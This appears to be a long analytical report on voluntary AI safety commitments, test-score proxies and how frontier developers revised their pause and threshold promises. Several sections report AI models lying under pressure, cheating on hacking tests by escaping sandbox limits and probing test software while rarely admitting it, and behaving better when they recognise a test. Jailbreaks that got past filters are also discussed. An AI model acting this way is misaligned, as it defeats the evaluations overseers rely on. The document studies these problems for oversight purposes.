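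A voluntary promise binds only those who sign it, which weakens the argument about laggards. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study of 104 large restaurant chains in the United Kingdom, of which 16 had signed the pledge to display calories. Twelve of those 16 displayed them, compared with six of the other 88. This difference is weak evidence that the pledge worked, because most of the chains that signed were probably displaying calories already, while the laggards stayed out. Knai and colleagues judged that the Deal had motivated only 4% of the plans to display calories. Some food companies told journalists that they would have preferred regulation, because it would have stopped rivals from avoiding the costs.

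The White House did better at recruiting companies that lagged on safety. Sixteen companies eventually signed, including some with little public record of safety work. The later signers' low compliance scores don't show whether the promise helped them, because Wang and colleagues scored every company at a single date. A company that scored 40% at the end of 2024 might have scored 10% or 40% before it signed. Most of the evidence is in dated public documents, so a researcher could apply the same 30 indicators to July 2023 and measure how much each company changed.

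Writing down existing practice therefore has some value, especially if a legislature later makes it compulsory for everyone. It becomes harmful when a company gets credit for an existing safeguard as if it were new, and officials delay a rule as a result. A company could avoid most of this confusion by stating which parts of its promise it already does and which are new.

### Why the comparison is harder for AI

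Ng and Popkin had purchase records from more than 60,000 households over thirteen years. They could measure the outcome in calories and compare the companies that had made the promise with many that had not. A researcher doing the same for AI would have none of these advantages.

The trend before the promise is very short. ChatGPT had been public for less than eight months when the first companies signed, and their safety practices were changing throughout that time. If a company published one safety report in 2022 and two in the first half of 2023, nobody can tell from this how many it would have published in 2025 without the promise.

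There is also no good comparison group. Nearly all the leading American developers signed, and the developers that didn't sign were smaller, less advanced or based in other countries. Researchers have compared signers with non-signers in the chemical and electricity industries, where many similar companies did not join. In AI, signers' practices also spread to other companies, because researchers read one another's papers and change jobs. If a non-signer copied a signer's safeguards, the two would differ less, and the promise would appear to have had less effect than it did.

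Between July 2023 and the end of 2024, the companies also faced an American executive order, two international summits, new government testing institutes and the European Union's AI Act, all of which may have influenced what they did. Ng and Popkin could separate the effect of the recession from other influences because they had data on many households. With seven companies and at least five possible causes, no statistical method can reliably separate their effects.

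The date of the promise is uncertain. According to *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, officials drew up the terms in consultation with leaders of the technology companies. Ee and O'Brien mention that Vice President Harris met the chief executives of leading AI companies in May 2023. Anything a company announced in May or June may have been a response to those talks. If so, the table above understates the promise's effect.

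The hardest problem is that the risk changes as models improve. Suppose a risk stands at 100 when a company makes a promise, and would have risen to 300 within three years as its models became more capable. With the promise, it rises only to 240. The promise has prevented 60 units of risk, but a before-and-after comparison shows an increase of 140. The food companies were in the opposite situation, because calories were already falling and any promise to reduce them looked successful.

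A regulator may therefore learn more from what a company had planned than from trends. Budgets, hiring plans and board papers from before the talks began would show which safeguards the company already intended to adopt. The regulator could also follow the model of the Responsibility Deal's delivery plans and ask each signer to list what it already does, what it has budgeted for and what it will add. A company would be tempted to present existing or budgeted safeguards as new, so the regulator would need to check the plan against the older documents.

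## When a test score stands in for the risk

Nobody can directly measure how likely an AI model is to cause a disaster, so developers measure a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the risk, and promise to keep it within a limit. In AI, the proxy is usually a test score. A promise about a score is easy to check and looks like an outcome commitment, but it lowers the risk only if changes in the score reflect changes in the risk.

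Suppose a developer has a set of questions about poisons and promises that its model will refuse 95% of them. The score could be a poor measure of the risk for three reasons. The questions might cover only textbook facts, when poisoners mostly need practical help. The developer might train the model to refuse those particular questions, so that the score no longer tracks the risk even if it once did. Or every question might be in English, so that the score tracks only the part of the risk that was easiest to test. Something like the last problem happened at xAI, whose earlier refusal tests had mistakenly used only the English questions from a set in six languages, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025).

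Economists use the term Goodhart's law for cases where a proxy stops working because people are aiming at it. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them to control the economy. The law applies to measures that worked until people aimed at them, unlike the earlier example of reports and security work, where the measure was badly chosen from the start.

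### xAI's limit on lying

Most frontier safety frameworks describe their thresholds in words, but xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (20 August 2025) set two numerical limits that a model had to meet to be deployed. One was for loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For this risk, xAI promised that its models would lie on fewer than half of the questions in MASK, a public test of honesty.

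MASK has about 1,000 questions. For each one, the tester asks the model about a fact in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then asks about the same fact neutrally in a separate conversation and compares the answers. In one question, the model's job is to promote the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model tells the tourist yes but answers no in the neutral conversation, it has lied. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

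xAI's reason for the limit was that a tendency to deceive may make loss of control more likely. There is some sense in this, because people who supervise a model depend partly on what it tells them. But *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. MASK measures whether a model will state a falsehood when its instructions push it to. A more dangerous model would have goals of its own, and would be honest and well behaved until people trusted it with something important. Such a model could get a perfect score. For this danger, the MASK score probably never tracked the risk.

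The limit was also loose. A model can lower its dishonesty rate by dodging questions, because a dodge does not count as a lie. According to the same post, an older model, Grok 2, lied on 63% of the questions, answered honestly on 14%, and evaded or had no clear belief on the other 23%. If it had dodged another 14% of the questions instead of lying, its dishonesty rate would have been 49%, which would have met the limit without any more honest answers. Grok 4, xAI's leading model when it set the limit, already had a rate of 43%, so the company did not have to change that model to meet it.

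xAI soon released models that exceeded the limit anyway.

| Model | Date | Version of the test | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | MASK | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | MASK | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | MASK | 47% with reasoning, 63% without |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | MASK | 49% with reasoning, 46% without |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | Modified MASK | 27% |
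| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 1.9% |

Grok Code Fast 1 came out six days after the framework. In its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), xAI explained that the score did not raise serious concerns because the company did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. That may be a fair assessment, but the framework had no exception for coding models. Such an exception is also odd for loss of control, since coding models often work as agents with access to a company's files and tools.

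A month later, Grok 4 Fast met the limit only when it reasoned before answering. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) also reports the effect of adding a short instruction to answer truthfully and not mislead the user. The rate fell from 47% to 21% with reasoning, and from 63% to 54% without. The instruction could be a simple and useful safeguard. But a developer near its limit could also pass by adding a few lines of text, which would do little about a model that had learned to hide its aims.

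Grok 4.1 passed narrowly, both with and without reasoning. On a separate test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, its rate was 19% with reasoning and 23% without, up from 7% for Grok 4. xAI had listed sycophancy alongside deception as a trait that may raise the risk of losing control, but had set no limit on sycophancy. A regulator who checked only the score covered by xAI's commitment would have missed the increase.

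### xAI's limit on dangerous answers

The other number concerned misuse. xAI had worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to write a private set of biology and chemistry questions, some harmless and some restricted. The restricted topics came from an analysis of the steps needed to make a weapon, such as getting round controls on laboratory supplies. xAI promised that its models would answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions.

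This proxy is much closer to its risk than MASK is, since a model that refuses such questions is less useful to a would-be attacker. But an attacker can reword the question and ask again. If each new wording had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, an attacker who tried 20 would succeed about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and a company may notice and block a persistent user. But someone who finds a jailbreak that works on every question can keep reusing it.

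xAI did not specify whether the limit applied to questions with jailbreaks. This makes a large difference. In November 2025, xAI reported that its filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions and none of the chemistry ones. When testers added text designed to trick the filter, it missed 20% and 12%. These figures are for the filter alone, and the model behind it might still have refused, so they don't show that xAI exceeded its limit. They do show how much a score can depend on whether the test includes an adversary.

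A test score also depends on which questions are asked. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* describes a version of Grok 4 that still complied with a plain request for instructions for making sarin, a nerve agent, after xAI had reported that it refused almost all harmful requests. The company soon fixed this. The post suggests that xAI's test questions may have been unrealistic, for example because they stated openly that the user wanted to do harm.

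Both limits were still in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) at the end of December, but neither is in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June 2026. Under the new version, xAI will proceed with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

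### Safety tests that mostly measure ability

A safety score can also improve because models are becoming more capable overall. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined each model's results into one capability score. They then checked how closely scores on various safety tests correlated with that score.

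Scores on many safety tests closely tracked models' general capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. Scores on tests of social bias and resistance to jailbreaks were much less closely related to capability. On tests of hazardous knowledge, more capable models looked more dangerous.

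A developer that promised to raise its TruthfulQA score could keep the promise by training a larger model, which it was going to do anyway, so the promise would change almost nothing about what the developer did. The score still has some value, because a capable model that knows more facts may well mislead fewer people by accident, but it is weak evidence of what the developer did for safety.

Most of the models and several of the tests in the study are now out of date. Some of the same researchers built MASK in 2025, partly to deal with this problem. MASK separates honesty from accuracy by comparing a model's statements with its own beliefs, so a model doesn't score better just by knowing more. *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*, an introduction by MASK's makers, explains that the test is about whether models "knowingly contradict their own beliefs under pressure".

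xAI's results suggest that the separation partly worked. Grok 4.1 was about as capable as Grok 4 on most of xAI's biology and chemistry tests, but somewhat less honest on MASK. That is too few models to estimate a correlation. Even if MASK measures honesty rather than ability, it may be the wrong kind of honesty for predicting loss of control, so a regulator has to check both.

### Models that cheat on tests

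A test score is also weaker evidence if the model got it by cheating. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had checked for cheating had attempted it. To test how well models could hack, AISI had them search for a hidden piece of text, called a flag, within set limits. It counted an action as cheating if it offered a shortcut to the goal and was either outside the scope of the task or against the rules.

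*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports how often five models cheated when AISI ran each one 475 times. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, or roughly 37 to 67 runs. Some models searched the web for answers, and others got round the limits of their sandbox or probed the software that ran the test. When AISI asked them about it afterwards, they acknowledged wrongdoing less than half the time. They often didn't mention cheating in their written reasoning, so a developer can't rely on that reasoning to catch it.

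A model that cheats on a hacking test looks more skilled than it is. If a developer has promised to add safeguards above a certain skill level, this error is fairly harmless, because the developer would add them too early. But the developer could also wrongly dismiss a worrying score as the result of cheating. Cheating does more damage when a high score counts as evidence of safety. Suppose a developer promises that its model will find and fix 90% of the security flaws in a set of programs. The model could reach 90% by editing the scoring software and leave the flaws in place.

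### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is in a test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares this to psychology experiments, in which people may act differently when they know they are being studied. It warns that the problem weakens both safety assessments and the rules that governments and companies build on them. xAI acknowledged this problem in the framework that set its limit on lying.

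A numerical example shows how much evidence this can destroy. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would sabotage its developer's work. A safe model passes the test 95% of the time, and a dangerous one that doesn't recognise the test passes 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%.

Suppose a dangerous model recognises the test half the time and always behaves well when it does. It passes 60% of the time overall, and the chance that a model that passed is dangerous is about 6.6%. If it always recognises the test, that chance rises to 10.5%, so a pass gives the regulator no reassurance.

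Developers can count how often a model mentions that it may be in a test, but this gives only a minimum for how often it recognises one. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 9% across its automated audits, in which another model acts out scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour. xAI acknowledged that the model might also have recognised tests without mentioning it. The rate was 10% for Grok 4 and 8% for Grok 4.1, so the part of the problem that xAI could measure had barely changed.

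Some tests are easy for a model to recognise. Readers of the AI Lab Watch post doubted that any recent model would believe it was a zoo's marketing assistant. xAI later changed its scoring for a similar reason. In MASK-Rectified, the version in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, a false answer no longer counts as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This is a reasonable correction, since playing a role isn't lying, but it means the 1.9% for Grok 4.6 can't be compared with the 49% for Grok 4.1. xAI's old limit of 50% would have been meaningless if applied to the new test.

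### Laboratory and road emissions from European cars

The same thing happened earlier with carmakers, and researchers could measure the results on the road. In 1998, European carmakers promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. They missed the target, and in 2009 the European Union replaced the promise with binding limits. For both the promise and the law, the proxy was a laboratory test in which a car on rollers followed a fixed, rather gentle pattern of speeds.

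The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared the official figures with drivers' actual fuel use in its *From Laboratory to Road* reports. The 2018 edition used data on about 1.3 million cars. Cars emitted about 8% more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and about 39% more by 2017.

The official average fell from about 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to about 119 in 2017, a cut of 30%. Adding back the gap between official and road emissions gives road emissions of about 184 grams in 2001 and 165 in 2017, a cut of only 10%. Carmakers therefore cut road emissions by about 19 grams, compared with 51 grams in the official figures.

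Much of the growth in the gap fits Goodhart's law. Carmakers had learned to prepare cars for the test, for instance by using low-resistance tyres and charging the battery fully beforehand. They also favoured technology that did especially well in the test, such as systems that switch off the engine when the car stops. The test had always left out factors such as air conditioning and fast driving. Real emissions did fall, though, so the proxy had some value.

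The figures for nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs, were worse. In 2014 the ICCT reported that, on the road, the newest diesel cars it had studied emitted about seven times the legal limit on average. The following year, Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted about 11 million cars worldwide with software that could recognise a test and reduce emissions during it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model might learn to do something similar in training without anyone intending it.

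Regulators responded with measurements closer to what cars emit in everyday driving. From 2017 the European Union phased in a more realistic laboratory test and began testing nitrogen oxides on the road with portable equipment. It also required new cars to record their own fuel use. The European Commission reported in 2024 that petrol cars registered in 2021 emitted about 24% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the new test, and diesel cars about 18% more. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times the official figure, largely because people charged them less often than assumed in the test. The new test was an improvement, but not for plug-in hybrids, which had only recently become popular.

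### Whether a poor number is better than a judgement

A developer could defend numerical limits by arguing that outsiders can at least check them. xAI's experience supports this, because bloggers could see without any interpretation that 71.9% was more than 50%.

The June 2026 framework makes such checks harder. According to xAI, Grok 4.6 scored below the framework's safety thresholds for hazardous knowledge, but the framework gives no figures for them. Grok 4.6 scored 67% on a test of practical virology on which human experts had scored about 22%, although the two figures may not cover the same questions. xAI may have good reasons to think that a model with this score offers attackers little help, but an outsider can't tell what score would have been too high.

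Judgement also has advantages over a fixed cutoff. Under the new framework, xAI is supposed to consider how reliable its tests were and what human testers found, so it could hold back a model that passed every benchmark but behaved suspiciously. A fixed cutoff would allow that release. It also gives the developer a reason to work on the score instead of on problems that nobody has measured.

The number is only clearly better if it is connected to the risk. A limit on the number of vowels in a model's answers would be very easy to check but would protect nobody. MASK is better than that, but it may not be much better for loss of control. The limit on restricted questions had a more plausible connection to the risk, so removing it was probably a greater loss.

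A developer can also combine a score limit with its own judgement, by applying the limit to every model and using judgement only to add further requirements. If the limit were 50%, a model that scored 60% could not be released, however good the developer's reasons for releasing it, and a model that scored 40% could still fail for some other reason. The developer would sometimes hold back a safe model because of a bad test, so it would need a way to replace the test, preferably before it knew how its next model scored.

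### How to validate a proxy

The best way to validate a proxy is to compare it with the harm itself, as the ICCT did with fuel records. AI developers can do this for common harms. A company that promises a low rate of bad answers on a test could check whether the rate is similar in a random sample of real conversations, with privacy protections. If the rate is 1% on the test and 8% in the sample, the test understates how often users get bad answers.

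Catastrophes are too rare to check a safety test against, so developers need indirect checks. One is to try the test on models with known faults. A team could secretly train some models to sabotage code under certain conditions, then ask a second team to run the usual safety test on them. xAI lists research on such models, which it calls model organisms, among the methods it may use under its 2026 framework. If the test caught all 20 faulty models, a regulator could be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of such models (because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05). Planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise by themselves, so the test could catch a smaller share of faulty models in practice.

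An outside tester could check whether Goodhart's law has affected a score by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty and keeping them secret. If a model refuses 99% of the published questions but only 80% of the secret ones, the developer has probably trained it too closely on the published set. The tester would need to replace the secret questions regularly, because they are less useful once developers have seen them.

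Developers could also compare tests that are meant to measure the same thing. xAI reported that, on the company's own set of jailbreaks, Grok 4.6 gave forbidden help in 0.04% of cases, down from 0.73% for Grok 4.5. On StrongREJECT, a public test, the rate rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. Both rates are low, and the difference may come from the kinds of attack in each set. But a company that had promised to improve on one of these tests could have announced success or failure, depending on which one it had picked.

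## Who interprets a promise and who can change it

A company that chooses its own safety test has some control over whether its model passes. This is an example of discretion, a company's freedom to decide what its commitment requires, judge whether it has met that commitment, and change it.

A company that promises not to release any model with "unacceptable" risks also decides which risks are unacceptable and whether its new model has them. If the model does, the company can publish a new version of the promise before the release. With a contract, a court can overrule either side's interpretation, and neither side can change the terms alone.

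A regulator can count only on the minimum that a promise requires. A developer with enough discretion sets that minimum itself, so its promise may guarantee very little.

### How firm the frameworks are

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined what the twelve published frameworks commit companies to do. They did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance and weighted by importance. Saying that the company "will" do something scored higher than saying that it "may consider" it.

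Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest, with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups. The table's right-hand column gives the score of an imaginary company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
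| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as who decides and who can object | 20% | 75% |

The companies did worst at identifying and analysing risks. Nine of the twelve scored zero on searching for unknown kinds of risk. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because most used words such as "severe" without defining them. Measures against losing control of a model were also very weak, with a median score of 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

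Stelling and colleagues concluded that the vague wording makes it hard to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments. In most frameworks, for example, the passages on pausing use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". A company that promises to consider a pause can keep its promise by holding a meeting about it, without pausing.

Ten of the twelve companies scored reasonably well on explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but seven scored 10% or less on giving someone the job of challenging that decision. Final authority usually rests with the company's executives.

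The scores describe documents, so a careful company with a short framework would score badly. They also partly reflect the method, which deliberately penalised discretion. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. Raters also disagree. Meta scored 21% here but 5% from AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of evidence.

A company could object that nuclear power's standards are too demanding for such a new industry. The combined score of 54% is a partial answer, because at least one AI company was willing to make each commitment behind it. However, 16 of the 65 best scores came from companies other than the five that Stelling and colleagues considered the most advanced. A company with weaker models can promise more because it is less likely to have to act on the promise.

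### Who decides at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's framework, much depends on who makes the decisions. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) analysed the April 2025 version in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, using affordance theory, which concerns the actions an object makes possible for its users. The theory grades how strongly an object pushes people towards or away from an action. A speed bump discourages fast driving, and a locked gate refuses entry. Coggins and colleagues sorted the framework's provisions into those that demand, request, encourage, allow, discourage or refuse an action.

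They first compared the framework with a list of 24 categories of AI risk compiled at MIT. The framework requests tests for some of the risks in three categories and research on three more. It merely allows OpenAI to test for the other 18. They found no provision that requires OpenAI to test for any risk.

A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews test results and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or a designee, appoints its members, provides its resources and can accept or reject its advice. The chief executive can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". This provision denies the group the power to block a decision, and it is the only one that Coggins and colleagues classed as refusing anything.

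OpenAI's board can reverse a decision. Coggins and colleagues gave this little weight, partly because the board tried and failed to hold Altman to account in 2023. Their doubt is reasonable, but the board might still be able to delay a model's release even though it couldn't remove the chief executive.

Some of their conclusions depend on how they define the terms. They argue that the framework can't demand anything because it is only a PDF file, but by that standard no voluntary policy could. They also found that it "encourages" OpenAI to release models with a "Medium" capability for severe harm, because OpenAI removed that level from the framework. "Allows" would be a fairer description, since removing a level that required no extra safeguards doesn't give OpenAI a reason to release anything.

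Their account of who holds power doesn't depend on those definitions. OpenAI's leaders interpret the framework and decide whether a model complies with it, and only the board can overrule them. The framework can still influence the company, as it probably did when OpenAI partly paused its training in August 2026, but the company's leaders also decided how much training could continue.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

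OpenAI's framework also provides that if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capabilities, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", as Coggins and colleagues quote it. The company must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim.

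The clause is based on marginal risk, which is the risk a company adds to what already exists. Suppose 10 people a year would get dangerous help from AI if every developer had good safeguards, and 100 would if one developer removed its safeguards. If a second developer did the same, the number might rise only to 105, a marginal risk of 5, because most attackers would already be using the first developer's model.

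The two companies then have trouble returning to safety. If either restores its safeguards alone, the number falls only from 105 to 100, which hardly seems worth the expense. If both do, it falls to 10. Each company can correctly say that its own safeguards make little difference, even though the two together cause nearly all the harm. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer makes this less likely, but the least careful company still determines how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards.

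The argument is weaker for models that act on their own. An attacker who can already use one unprotected model gains little from a second, but if a model escapes from one company, carelessness at another company doesn't reduce the damage. If two companies each run an independent 2% risk of such a disaster, the chance of at least one is about 4%, and either company can cut that roughly in half by eliminating its own risk.

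Stelling and colleagues found similar provisions in other frameworks. Google DeepMind's newer framework lets the company justify releasing a model on the grounds that it increases risk only slightly relative to competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so the threshold might not apply if a rival's model were also dangerous. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones and Anthropic's own contribution to the risk was therefore small.

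Anthropic had taken the opposite position in 2023. In a footnote to its first policy, it wrote that if other companies' language models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The company said it was ruling out this excuse because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build more powerful models exceeded its ability to make them safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The version in force until February 2026 still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

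On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that promise with two lists. The first contains what it plans to do whatever its rivals do. Anthropic recommends the more demanding measures in the second list for the whole industry, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in some circumstances. In February, it defined such models as ones that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

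| Situation, if Anthropic's safeguards are not good enough | Policy of 2023 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of all its rivals | Pause | Delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead |
| Every rival with a comparable model has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until its own safeguards match theirs |
| At least one close rival has weak safeguards | Pause | No promise to delay |

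The last row matters most, because a single careless rival is enough for it to apply to Anthropic. If Anthropic had five close rivals, and each had an independent 80% chance of proving that its safeguards were strong, the chance that all five would do so would be only about 33%. Anthropic also decides whether it has a lead and whether the evidence about its rivals is good enough.

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it might pause in other cases too, and in the July version of its policy it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" in them. The statement may be sincere, but the company could honor it without ever pausing.

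The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, makes judgement calls about what it means. The officer and the chief executive decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and they jointly propose changes to the policy. The board must approve those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board. Both the board and the Trust must approve any risk report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals.

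In return for the weaker promise, outsiders get more information. Anthropic must now publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. It also sets public safety goals and reports whether it met them, but it describes these goals as "not hard commitments".

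### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic mainly argued that the total risk depends on every developer. If it paused and others did not, it said, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

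In its announcement, Anthropic gave three further reasons. It had expected clear signs when a model crossed a threshold, but the results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended.

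The second reason was that governments had not acted as Anthropic had hoped. Anthropic had planned to use evidence from its thresholds to persuade others to adopt the same safeguards, but the evidence was ambiguous and persuaded few people, and American politics had turned towards competition and growth.

Finally, Anthropic doubted that it could meet the highest standards alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to reach, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

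Anthropic deserves some credit for explaining in public what it was giving up. A company that wanted only to avoid criticism could have kept the word "pause" and quietly lowered the standard that would trigger one.

The argument about rivals is less convincing. Anthropic hoped in 2023 that its policy would encourage other companies to adopt similar ones, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months. A promise that depends on rivals' behaviour gives them less of an example to follow. The argument is also weaker for models that act on their own than for misuse, because each company's safeguards against the former matter whatever the others do. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared, pausing while careless rivals continued, had not yet arisen.

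### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed the change amounted to breaking its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Many expected Anthropic to keep making some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans. Mowshowitz also asked why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. *The Wall Street Journal* had attributed the change to competitive pressure, an explanation he thought was oversimplified but not wrong.

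On a literal reading, Anthropic broke no promise by changing the policy, because the first version allowed updates with the board's approval. But that version gave readers reason to expect more stability. Anthropic expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a safety level. The only substantial loosening it described was for an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe, and even then Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments. Rivals that are merely less careful are a much more ordinary problem that Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023.

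The pause promise was substantive while it lasted. It earned Anthropic credit for 29 months and encouraged the company to build better safeguards. But Anthropic could withdraw the promise, and did so before reaching the levels at which it expected the safeguards to be hardest to provide.

### Pause promises across the industry

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled promises to pause on their own as they approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The index's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

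The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey of the companies. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded each company from A to F in each area. They chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic also received the highest grade for safety frameworks alone, a B-. Anthropic's overall grade was the same as in the previous edition, which came out before the company dropped the pause promise.

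The grades are a poor measure of how far any company has retreated, because only four of the 37 indicators concern frameworks and a company can offset a weaker promise by publishing more. The institute doesn't disclose individual experts' grades, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed. The finding about pause promises is more useful than the grades because readers can check it against the old and new policies.

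Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the seven experts, said companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than Anthropic's text, which requires the company to argue that the benefits justify the risks. But Anthropic would judge that argument itself, so Russell's fear is understandable. The index recommended that Anthropic restore its promise to pause, and that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

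### Revising rules as the science improves

The best argument for discretion is that the science is too young for permanent rules. Some commitments have already turned out to be badly designed. The first version of Anthropic's policy required a full round of tests every three months, and the company found that its staff were rushing the tests.

But a company can give the same defence for a change that merely suits it. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests to six months. The extra days had produced better tests, so the extension was a response to experience. It was also much longer than it needed to be to cover a three-day delay, and it halved the number of tests the policy required.

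The timing of a change can help to show which kind it is.

| Change | What was happening at the time | The company's reason |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025: Anthropic dropped a promise to define tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below | It first applied its ASL-3 safeguards two months later | Dangerous abilities don't fall into neat levels |
| August 2025: xAI's final framework omitted the capability thresholds in its draft | Grok 4, released in July, already exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking | SaferAI found no clear justification for the framework's changes |
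| February 2026: Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause | Two weeks earlier, it had said that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder | A pause by one company might not make the world safer |

Anthropic followed the same pattern in May 2025, when it narrowed its security promise about a week before it first applied. Some changes in wording also fit the pattern. For example, xAI committed in its draft to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, but wrote in the final version only that it "may" do so.

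A regulator can treat the timing of a policy change as evidence of whether a company is trying to escape a limit. Suppose an honest company revises its policy once a year, at a random time. The chance that the revision falls in the two months before a limit would take effect is about one in six. If a company that wants to escape the limit always makes its change in those two months, a change at that point is six times as likely from that company as from the honest one, and two such changes are 36 times as likely.

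However, honest revisions also tend to come shortly before a rule applies, because that is when staff study it most closely and find its faults. If half of honest revisions fall in the same two months, a company that wants to escape the rule is only twice as likely as an honest one to make a single suspicious change, and only four times as likely to make two. Timing alone is enough reason to ask questions, but it is weak evidence of motive.

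The February 2026 case is ambiguous for another reason. The threshold that Anthropic was finding hard to rule out would have required a written case about the risks of misaligned models. The company had already voluntarily published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, so it was not making the change simply to avoid writing one. But it did so as its models approached the levels at which a promise to pause would have mattered most.

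If a company's first thresholds were honest guesses, better evidence should lead it to loosen some and tighten others. Anthropic has tightened its policy in places. In March 2025 it added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes, and in April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports.

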